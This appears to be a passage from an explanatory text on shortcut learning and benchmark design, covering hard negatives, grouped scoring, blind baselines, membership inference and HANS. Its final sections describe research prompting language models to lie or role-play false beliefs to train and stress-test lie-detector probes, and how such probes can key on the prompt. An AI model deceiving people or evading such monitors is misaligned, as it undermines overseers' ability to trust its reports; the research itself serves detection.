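Two random nodes in a large graph rarely share a neighbour. If a graph has n nodes with k links each, spread evenly, two random nodes share about k²/n neighbours on average. For 100,000 nodes with 10 links each, this is 0.001. Linked pairs often share neighbours, since friends tend to have friends in common. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, found that almost none of the randomly chosen negative pairs in three standard benchmarks had a common neighbour. A classifier can therefore reject nearly all of these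 negatives by checking for a common neighbour, which is easier than predicting links.

Li and colleagues built harder test sets with a procedure called HeaRT, leaving the training data unchanged. For each true link, HeaRT creates 500 negatives by keeping one of the two nodes and replacing the other. The replacements are nodes that score highly under simple rules as likely partners for the kept node, for example because they share neighbours with it or have similar features.

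The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of some of the methods on two citation networks of scientific papers. A true link scores 1 if it ranks above all its negatives, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The MRR is the average of these scores.

| Method | Cora, random negatives | Cora, hard negatives | ogbl-citation2, random negatives | ogbl-citation2, hard negatives |
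|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting common neighbours | 21.0% | 9.8% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
| GraphSAGE, a graph neural network | 37.8% | 14.7% | 83.1% | 22.1% |
| NCN, which adds common-neighbour information | 32.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 23.4% |
| NCNC, an extension of NCN | 29.0% | 15.0% | 89.8% | 19.6% |

On ogbl-citation2, the scores fell by about three quarters even though each true link was ranked against half as many negatives as before. NCNC fell from first place to fifth. On Cora, an older network called GAE rose from tenth to first. Some of the change in Cora's rankings may be noise, because the scores with random negatives varied widely between training runs. Across all seven datasets, however, the simpler methods placed in the top three ten times with hard negatives, compared with five times with random ones.

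In later work, scores also depend on the choice of negatives. *TGSBM* (2026) reports that the score of LPFormer, a newer model, fell from 65.42 to 9.90 on one dataset under HeaRT. *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026) introduces a model for graphs that change over time. The model beats TPNet, the strongest earlier model, by 13.69 points on one dataset when the negatives are pairs that had interacted in the past, but TPNet still does better against random negatives.

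Hard negatives can also overcorrect, pushing a rule's score below chance, because they are selected for looking like links. With 500 negatives per link, ranking at random would give an MRR of about 1.4%. On another citation network, Pubmed, a rule that ranks pairs by the length of the shortest path between them scored 0.9%. Such a low score is weak evidence of how useful the rule would be on an ordinary set of candidates.

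Matching is less extreme because it removes only the difference between positives and negatives. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), each negative keeps the source page of a true link but replaces the target with an unlinked page that has a similar number of incoming links, so a model can no longer succeed just by choosing popular pages.

### Scoring within groups

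Researchers can also remove an easier test without generating new negatives. They group the examples by their result on the easier test, calculate the AUC within each group, and average the AUCs. For example, Zech and colleagues calculated separate scores for Mount Sinai and NIH, comparing pneumonia scans only with other scans from the same hospital.

Stadelmaier, Malone and Eggeling (2026), in *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction*, applied this to a related problem in immunology. Their target task was to predict whether a peptide provokes a T-cell response, without specifying the receptor. The data contained 14,707 peptides that did and 20,904 that didn't. Most of the tested peptides from one herpesvirus were positive, and most of those from the vaccinia virus were negative, so recognising the virus was an easier test. Recognising which version (allele) of the MHC molecule displays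 the peptide was another, because the share of positives also differed between alleles.

The researchers grouped peptides by source and MHC allele. Several alleles can display the same peptide, so a peptide may belong to more than one group. To avoid counting it several times, they divided its weight equally among its groups, so a peptide in three groups had a weight of one third in each. The overall score was the average of the groups' AUCs, with each group weighted by the total weight of its peptides.

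Adjusting for source or allele alone lowered the basic model's AUC by 0.06, and adjusting for both lowered it by a further 0.07. The model also gave higher scores to herpesvirus peptides than to vaccinia peptides with the same true label, which is direct evidence that it used the source.

Stadelmaier and colleagues then tried to prevent the shortcut. They trained a second network to identify a peptide's source from the first network's internal representation, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded. This made the scores with and without the source adjustment almost equal. But the score adjusted for both source and allele fell slightly, so removing the shortcut did not help the model learn the target task. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning a separate model for each source worked better. For human peptides, this method reached an AUC of 0.615 for one class of MHC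 molecules and 0.68 for the other.

Scoring within groups removes only the easier tests that the researchers know about and can measure. In this study, 30% of the peptides for one MHC class and 67% for the other had no predicted allele, so they went into a default group. The authors argue that allele shortcuts are unlikely in that group, but their score does not correct for any that exist. Each group also needs both positives and negatives, and small groups give noisy scores.

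### Vulnerable code and its patch

Paired tests take matching further by giving every positive its own nearly identical negative. They are common in software security research, where the target task is to decide whether a piece of code is vulnerable. When programmers fix a vulnerable function, the old version becomes the positive and the patched version the negative. Both versions usually have the same purpose, author and style, so a classifier can't use these to tell them apart.

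PrimeVul is a widely used dataset of this kind. According to *AEGIS* (2026), it contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, and its test set includes 435 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it labels the vulnerable version vulnerable and the patched version benign.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 language models on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources. They compared the share of correct pairs with the F1 score, a common metric that combines precision and recall but doesn't account for the pairing. The table shows four of the models and two rules that don't use the code.

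| Model or rule | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Pair reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Flag at random, half the time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

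Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, as high as the best of these models. Flagging each function with probability one half gets 25% of the pairs right, more than almost all of the models, but it reverses just as many. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. A rule that flags every function with the same probability p gets a share p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share, so its expected difference is zero. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 68, 64 gave the two versions the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts had been independent. The models had mostly responded to what the two versions have in common.

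Newer systems do better. *SBVUL* (2026) uses one AI agent to find suspicious statements and a second to confirm or reject each one. It got up to 42% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier method tested. With its best model, Claude Opus 5.5, it still confirmed at least one supposed vulnerability in 54% of the patched functions. *PatchCon* (2026) reports that training on pairs also helps, raising pair accuracy from 4.9% to 32.6% on a dataset of Linux functions.

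Published scores are hard to compare across papers. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of the PrimeVul pairs right, whereas the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through an API got 7–18% of a sample of those pairs right. A gap this large suggests that the procedures differed. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some functions are vulnerable only when other code calls them in a certain way, which the function's own text does not show.

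Pairing each vulnerable function with its patched version creates another easier test, which is to pick the shorter function. Patches usually add code, so this rule finds the vulnerable version in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. A model that sees one function at a time can't compare lengths directly, but its scores can still depend on length. Cichoń and Dmitruk examined this possibility using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The probes ranked the vulnerable version above its patch in 76–83% of pairs, less often than the length rule would.

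On the 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, the median probe still ranked 78% correctly, so length does not fully explain its success. But on the 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code, the median was only 55%. The probes had mainly learned to detect the kind of code that patches add. A detector trained on pairs could learn the same shortcut, which would raise its score on the usual pair metric.

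### When most real negatives are easy

One objection to hard negatives is that they misrepresent how people will use a classifier. If nearly all the negatives in practice are easy, a classifier that solves only the easier test may be good enough. Gfeller and colleagues make this argument about T-cell receptors. A receptor that closely resembles a binder but does not bind is rare in a patient's blood, so they consider a tool that excludes 99.9% of non-binders sufficient for many purposes.

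Whether this is enough depends on the base rate. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 receptors in a sample bind an epitope, and a tool accepts all 10 and rejects 99.9% of the others. It also accepts about 100 non-binders, so its precision is 9%. A laboratory could test all 110 candidates, but a doctor could not treat the tool's answer as a diagnosis. If the tool rejected only 99% of the non-binders, it would accept about 1,000 of them. Its AUC would still be at least 0.99, so a high AUC does not guarantee a usable list of candidates.

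Even a random sample of the real negatives can give a misleading score when the task is to rank candidates. Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Wasting Time?*, studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Models fill in a missing entry by ranking every entity in the graph. If 100 wrong answers outrank the right one in a graph with 2.5 million entities, the right answer has a reciprocal rank of 1/101, or about 0.01. A random sample of 500 entities has only about a 2% chance of including any of those 100 wrong answers, so the right answer would almost always rank first and score 1.

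Cornell and colleagues found that random samples overstated the full-ranking scores by up to 40 percentage points. They then sampled mostly plausible candidates, such as places for a question about where someone lives. On a graph of this size, sampling 2% of the entities this way gave an accurate estimate in about 20 seconds, compared with 30 minutes for the full ranking. Here the harder negatives represented actual use better than random ones.

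Different test sets therefore answer different questions:

| Negatives in the test set | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Random, from another source | Can the classifier separate the positives from this particular collection, by whatever means? |
| Random, from the same source as the positives | How well does it separate positives from the mix of negatives found in practice? |
| Shuffled pairs | Can it tell an item's known partners from the other partners in the dataset? |
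| Hard for a particular easier test | What can it do where that test fails? |
| From the same group as the positives | Does it rank examples correctly when the grouping variable can't help? |
| Patched versions of the positives | Does its verdict change correctly when the vulnerability is fixed? |

Researchers can answer both the practical question and the question about the target task by reporting specificity separately for easy and hard negatives. If a share h of the negatives in practice are hard, the overall specificity is

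h × (specificity on hard negatives) + (1 − h) × (specificity on easy negatives).

A classifier that rejects every easy negative and half of the hard ones has an overall specificity of 99.9% when 0.2% of the negatives are hard, but only 95% when 10% are. It could therefore be adequate for screening ordinary blood samples but inadequate for choosing among receptors already selected for their similarity to known binders.

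## Baselines that are denied the information the task needs

A blind baseline can reveal easier tests that nobody suspected, whereas matching and grouping only remove those that researchers already know about. Researchers remove the information the target task requires from the input and measure how well a simple method does with the rest. The method can't solve the target task, so a score above chance means the data contain an easier test, and the score indicates how strong that test is.

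Write r for the part of the input that remains. The most accurate blind method gives the likeliest answer for each value of r, so its accuracy is

Σ P(r) × max P(y | r),

where the sum runs over all values of r and the maximum over all answers y. Lowry-Duda's network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 was a baseline of this kind, and there arithmetic gives the sum exactly. Nobody can calculate it for text or images. A trained classifier's score on new examples then gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

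### Setting up the baseline

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Reduce every training and test example to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

A model trained on complete inputs is a poor substitute for one trained on reduced inputs, since it may fail on them only because they look unfamiliar.

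The information a baseline should withhold depends on which easier test it is meant to detect. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark of questions about images, includes one baseline without the image and another without the question. In the second, models still receive the image and any multiple-choice options, so a high score would mean that they can find the answer from these alone.

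A stronger baseline can find more cues, but it can also overfit, so researchers have to score it on examples it has not seen.

Researchers who discard questions that models can answer blind need to take particular care in setting the chance level, because lucky guesses count as solutions. *DatBench* (2026) gave 27 models image questions without the images and removed the questions they could solve. It set a higher threshold for removing multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess correctly.

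### Judging a sentence without its context

Blind baselines became prominent in language processing through natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence. On SNLI, a popular dataset, their classifier was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label and 89.3% for the best system that read both sentences.

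The cue came from the crowd workers who wrote the examples. They saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels, and they tended to use certain words for certain labels. Poliak and colleagues looked for these words by calculating how often each word occurred with each label. If a word nearly always occurs with one label, a classifier can use it to predict that label without the caption.

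A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each example did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On a dataset about added adjectives, it was right 85.3% of the time, but so was that constant guess, so the score is no evidence of a cue in the second sentences. In a dataset about pronouns, the examples came in pairs with nearly identical second sentences, one with the pronoun replaced by the right noun and the other by the wrong noun. The shortcut failed there, and the classifier scored 50%. The best published system, which read both sentences, did no better, so there was not yet evidence that any model could do the task.

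Some success without the withheld information may be legitimate. A classifier that encodes how many chromosomes people have can often predict whether a sentence about them is true. Poliak and colleagues consider using such knowledge more defensible than exploiting quirks of the data, though still contrary to the spirit of the task.

### A fake-news corpus with near-perfect scores

Classifiers routinely score above 98% on ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated what these classifiers had learned. All 21,417 real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier could therefore score well by identifying the source, without judging whether the article was true.

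Real articles in the corpus have the subject label "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other labels, so a classifier that saw only the label made no errors. The agency's name appeared in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, so checking for the name would correctly classify 99.6% of the corpus.

The corpus also contained thousands of duplicates, so about 19% of the test articles had appeared word for word in training. Verma removed the duplicates and the agency's name, withheld the subject label, and trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs.

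| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject label only | 1.000 |
| Title and text, before cleaning | 0.994 |
| Title and text, after cleaning | 0.981 |
| After cleaning, with only 543 training articles | 0.933 |
| After cleaning, title only | 0.927 |
| After cleaning, without the 1,000 most informative words | 0.926 |
| Nothing (always "fake", after cleaning) | 0.631 |

Cleaning removed the obvious cues but lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The remaining cue was the publishers' style. Words such as "said" and weekday names indicated a Reuters article, while "video" and "featured image" indicated a fake one. Deleting the thousand most predictive words did not remove this cue because so many other words also reflected it.

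The classifier that reads the cleaned articles is close to a blind baseline, because checking a news report usually requires outside evidence and this classifier has no source of facts. Its score of 0.981 is therefore better evidence that the publishers differ than that the classifier can recognise falsehood.

Verma also trained classifiers on articles about some subjects and tested them on articles about others. The best simple classifier's average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision depends on the share of articles that are fake, which fell from 46% to 12%, although Verma treats the drop as a loss of ranking ability that this change can't explain. The AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987.

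A larger pretrained model, DistilBERT, scored higher than the simple classifier on the original mix of subjects, but its score fell further on new ones, to an AUC of 0.965. It labelled nearly every article on the new subjects fake, for an F1 of 0.26, compared with 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects. Splitting the articles by date instead of subject hardly lowered either model's scores, presumably because the publishers' styles had stayed the same.

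All the models performed close to chance on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, with AUCs of 0.54–0.57. None was as accurate as always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the news articles, so the change in length may explain part of the failure.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members. Auditors can use membership inference to look for copyrighted material or leaked test questions, or to check whether a model has "unlearned" data that its developer tried to remove. The methods are called attacks, and many use the model's loss on the text, since a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. The task therefore requires access to the model. A blind baseline uses only the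 text and never queries the model.

#### How members and non-members came to differ by date

For a fair test, members and non-members should differ only in whether the model trained on them. Researchers who train their own model can ensure this by setting aside a random part of the data. Developers of large language models rarely provide such a set, and many don't disclose their training data at all. Researchers therefore assembled the two classes afterwards, taking members from sources the model had probably trained on and non-members from texts published after its training data ended.

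WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. For a model trained between those dates, the non-members cannot have been in its training data, but anyone who can estimate a page's age can tell the classes apart.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much this gap in dates helps the attacks. They tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public and has an official test set. When members came from the training set and non-members from the test set, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack scored 0.579 against the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the same attack scored 0.796.

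The model hadn't changed, so it could not have been leaking more about its training data. The newer articles were less familiar. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data, compared with over 30% for the original non-members. A model tends to predict familiar phrases well even in an article it has never seen, so an attack based on loss partly measures how old the text is. A blind baseline alone could not show that the attack responds to this easier test of telling older text from newer, but the rise from 0.579 to 0.796 is evidence that it does.

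#### Attacks that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, applied three blind methods to eight published datasets:

- **Date detection** extracts the dates in a text and labels it a member if all of them fall before a cutoff.
- **Bag of words** trains a classifier on which words a text contains, ignoring their order.
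- **Rare-phrase selection** finds words, short phrases or character sequences that are much more common in members, then labels any new text that contains one of them a member.

Privacy researchers often report recall at a low false-positive rate, because confidently identifying even a few training texts is a serious leak. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that a method wrongly labels as members, or 1 minus the specificity. An attack that guesses at random has recall equal to this rate.

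| Dataset | Metric | Chance | Best published attack | Best blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Recall at 5% false positives | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.5 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Recall at 1% false positives | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Recall at 1% false positives | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
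| LAION-MI (image captions) | Recall at 1% false positives | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Recall at 1% false positives | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, date detection alone had a recall of 52.3%, higher than the best attack's. In the comparison of one month of arXiv papers with all earlier ones, a rule that labelled a paper a member if it cited only pre-2022 work found 10.6% of the members with no false positives. Even adjacent months differed. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a computer-vision conference.

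Some cues had nothing to do with the age of the text. In LAION-MI, the non-members were captions machine-translated into English, so they lacked some unusual characters found in the members. In the Gutenberg dataset, the books were matched by year of publication, but Project Gutenberg changed the format of its prefaces after adding the members and before adding the non-members. For instance, it changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html".

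The blind methods did not beat the attacks under every condition. When Das and colleagues repeated the BookMIA test with no author in both the training and test data, the blind method's AUC fell to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880. When they ignored the formatting of the Gutenberg books, blind recall fell to 16.6%, below the best attack's 18.8%. They also had to rebuild the Gutenberg data and some of the arXiv data from published descriptions, so those comparisons don't use exactly the same texts. Their classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, unlike attacks that simply apply a threshold to the loss.

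These qualifications matter when comparing methods, but they don't make the datasets valid tests of leakage. If a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.80 without the model, we can't estimate how much the model leaks by comparing an attack's AUC of 0.88 with the chance level of 0.5. Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers had split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile.

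#### Taking both classes from one training run

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that even the Pile's official split has a flaw. Some Pythia models were trained on a deduplicated training set, but the test set was not deduplicated in the same way. If a rare document appeared twice in the training set, one copy was removed, but if it appeared twice in the test set, both remained. Removing test documents that overlap with the training data doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves an unusual selection of non-members. On some splits made this way, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

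CheckMIABench avoids these problems by taking both classes from the data of a single training run. Developers usually remove duplicates, cut the text into pieces of equal length and shuffle them before training. Some also publish the order of the pieces and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At a given checkpoint, the pieces already used are members and those not yet used are non-members. Because the pieces were shuffled, the two classes have the same distribution of dates, topics and formats.

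For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000. They drew members from all the steps before it and non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which end roughly where the model starts its second pass through the data. After that point, every piece would be a member. They did the same for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | AUC on Pythia | AUC on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Four blind classifiers | 0.490–0.505 | 0.491–0.496 |
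| Published attacks | 0.487–0.513 | 0.490–0.521 |

Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so all these scores are compatible with chance. The highest recall at 1% false positives was 2.5%, for one attack on the smallest Pythia model. This may be a fluke, because the same attack had a recall of only 0.6% on the largest model, and attacks generally work better on larger models.

Language models may still leak information about their training data despite these results. A test of this size could easily miss an attack with a true AUC of 0.52. Duan and colleagues found that attacks do noticeably better on text the model has seen recently, but most members in this benchmark come from much earlier in training. Wang and colleagues also mention a stronger attack that succeeds on pretraining data, but they lacked the resources to train the many additional models needed to test it. Their own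 method works only when developers publish the data, its order and the checkpoints.

### Image questions without the image

Many benchmarks for models that process images and text consist of questions about pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 such questions without the pictures. On six popular benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail, as if they could see it.

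The researchers then trained a small, text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the result is weak evidence about medical skill, but it shows that the questions contain strong cues to their answers.

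The figure of 70–80% somewhat overstates how much the cues contribute, because it includes answers that were correct by chance. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 43.8% of the time without the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. With five options, random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting this from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%.

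The wording of the prompt also affects the strength of a blind baseline. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. They suggest that a model behaving as if it can see the image uses cues it ignores when guessing. If so, a test that asks models to guess would miss some shortcuts.

To repair the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of the questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so this filter discards many sound questions. Because every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, a model that repeats its answer with the image is certain to be wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored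 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below chance. The researchers say that the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

#### Knowledge and learned patterns

A model can answer without the image because it knows the subject or because it has learned the benchmark's patterns. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations by dividing a benchmark's questions into five parts, training a text-only model on four, and testing it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, so every question is scored with a model that did not train on it. The model's improvement over its score before training measures what it learned from the benchmark's patterns.

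On VSI-Bench, which asks about spaces shown in videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. One reason is that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, training made almost no difference. But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge of the subjects.

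Such patterns can also affect ordinary training. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. Most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding could therefore have been achieved without using the videos.

Some image benchmarks are hard to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 1–9% of the benchmark's questions correctly without it, but *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

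### Unused cues and missed cues

A successful blind baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but a model with the full input may not use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes a test of this for natural language inference. The researchers took examples that a blind classifier had answered correctly and edited the context to change the right answer. Models trained on both sentences still used the context, even when the rest of the example pointed strongly to the old answer.

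Comparing overall accuracy can't show whether a model relies on the shortcut either. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that the difference between a model's accuracy and a blind predictor's equals the model's gains (the share of examples that only the model gets right) minus its losses (the share that only the blind predictor gets right). If both score 70%, the model may be copying the shortcut, or its gains and losses may each be 20% of all examples.

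A blind baseline that scores at chance, however, may have missed the cue. On WikiMIA, date detection alone would have revealed a much weaker shortcut than the bag-of-words classifier did. The cue may also be in the input that the researchers withheld. A text-only baseline for questions about X-rays could never detect a hospital's metal token, which appears only in the image.

Some cues appear only when two parts of the input are combined. Feng and colleagues built an example by adding a code word to each sentence of an inference pair. Each code word occurred equally often with all three labels, but each combination of two code words occurred with only one. A classifier given both sentences could get every answer right from the code words alone, even though a classifier given only one sentence could do no better than chance.

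They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word was enough to solve 15% of the examples the first classifier had missed. In one of them, the word "camera" led the classifier to correctly label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction of the first sentence. The training data contained similar examples in which children smiled at cameras.

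A blind baseline's failure is more convincing when the way the data was built also gives a reason to expect it. In CheckMIABench, random shuffling determined which texts were members, and the blind classifiers' scores near 0.5 help confirm that the researchers carried out the method correctly.

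## Test sets on which the easier test gives the wrong answer

To find out whether a model relies on an easier test, researchers can name the test they suspect and collect examples on which that test gives the wrong answer. Pfungst did this with Hans when he asked for 3 + 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap.

On such a test set, every positive fails the easier test and every negative passes it. Both t and s are zero, so the easier test's AUC, (t + s)/2, is 0. An AUC near 1 is therefore evidence that a classifier solves the target task, and an AUC near 0 is evidence that it relies on the easier test. An AUC near 0.5 is evidence for neither.

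Many classifiers use both to some extent. Suppose a classifier's score is ay + be plus random noise, where y is the right answer and e is the easier test's answer, both +1 or −1. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On ordinary examples e usually equals y, so the two contributions add up. On the new test set e = −y, so they work against each other and

AUC = Φ(√2(a − b)),

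where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a = b, the AUC is 0.5 even though the classifier uses both. If a = 1 and b = 2, it is 0.08, but the same classifier would score 0.73 on examples where e is random. A score near 0 shows that the easier test outweighs the target, and the classifier may still have learned a good deal about the target.

The design works only partly when the easier test checks a necessary condition, because every positive passes that test. Even if all the negatives are hard, the easier test's AUC cannot fall below 0.5, as with the check for small factors.

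### Sentence pairs that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this idea to natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. They suspected that classifiers used three rules, and built a test set called HANS to check:

- **Word overlap** accepts the second sentence if all its words occur in the first. It wrongly infers "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer".
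- **Subsequence** accepts it if its words occur in the first sentence as an unbroken string. It wrongly infers "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced".
- **Constituent** accepts it if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. It wrongly infers "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

The training data favored these rules. Of the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, a standard dataset, 2,158 supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a classifier could label them correctly with a second shortcut based on the negation.

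HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. One of the three rules accepts every pair, but the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them. The informative score is accuracy on the other half, the hard negatives. Four models trained on MNLI accepted almost every pair, and their accuracy on the hard negatives was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 84% on MNLI but misclassified every pair with subject and object swapped. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%), so the rules probably did not cause their errors.

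Most of the models did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates to the training data. But the added data could introduce a new shortcut. In one experiment they left out the pairs in which the second sentence follows from a passive first sentence, and BERT then got all of those pairs wrong. The added data still contained passives from which the second sentence does not follow, so BERT had probably learned to answer "does not follow" for any passive.

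Accuracy on an ordinary test set reveals little about how a classifier will do when the easier test gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66%. A result from a single training run may therefore be weak evidence about the architecture or the training data.

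Researchers still use HANS to test small models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a basic BERT model with ordinary training scored 9.5% on the hard negatives for word overlap. A method that finds shortcuts and reduces their influence raised the score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Larger models need less help. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly on HANS and similar datasets when given only the question, but much better with a few worked examples in the prompt.

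*JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, contained a word-overlap shortcut. Its developers rescored each model on questions where the shortcut could not help. The weaker models' scores fell the most, and GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 percentage points.

### How researchers train lie detectors

Many lie detectors for language models are probes, which read the model's internal activations. Probes could be useful when nothing in the text reveals a lie. Training one requires examples of honest and dishonest answers. Models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers usually tell them to lie.

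*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's answer to two different prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The researchers discard the activations for the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true. The rest of the statement is identical in both classes, and the instruction alone determines the label. A blind baseline that read only the instruction would make no errors.

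Such a probe may learn to recognise an intention to deceive, as its designers hope. It may also learn to recognise the instruction, the role it assigns, or a conflict between the instruction and the statement. All of these fit the training labels equally well.

### Both answers under the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers asked three models 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered once as "a helpful assistant" and once in character, which gave 8,916 answers. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly.

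In this dataset, too, the prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore added a condition in which both answers follow the same character prompt. For example, a probe must rank "the landing was real" above "the landing was staged" when both are given as a conspiracy theorist's answers. In another control, both answers follow the assistant prompt.

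The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made the second Marks/Bürger probe by adapting the first to a chat format.

| Probe | Difference between honest and dishonest training examples | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character prompt | Both under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
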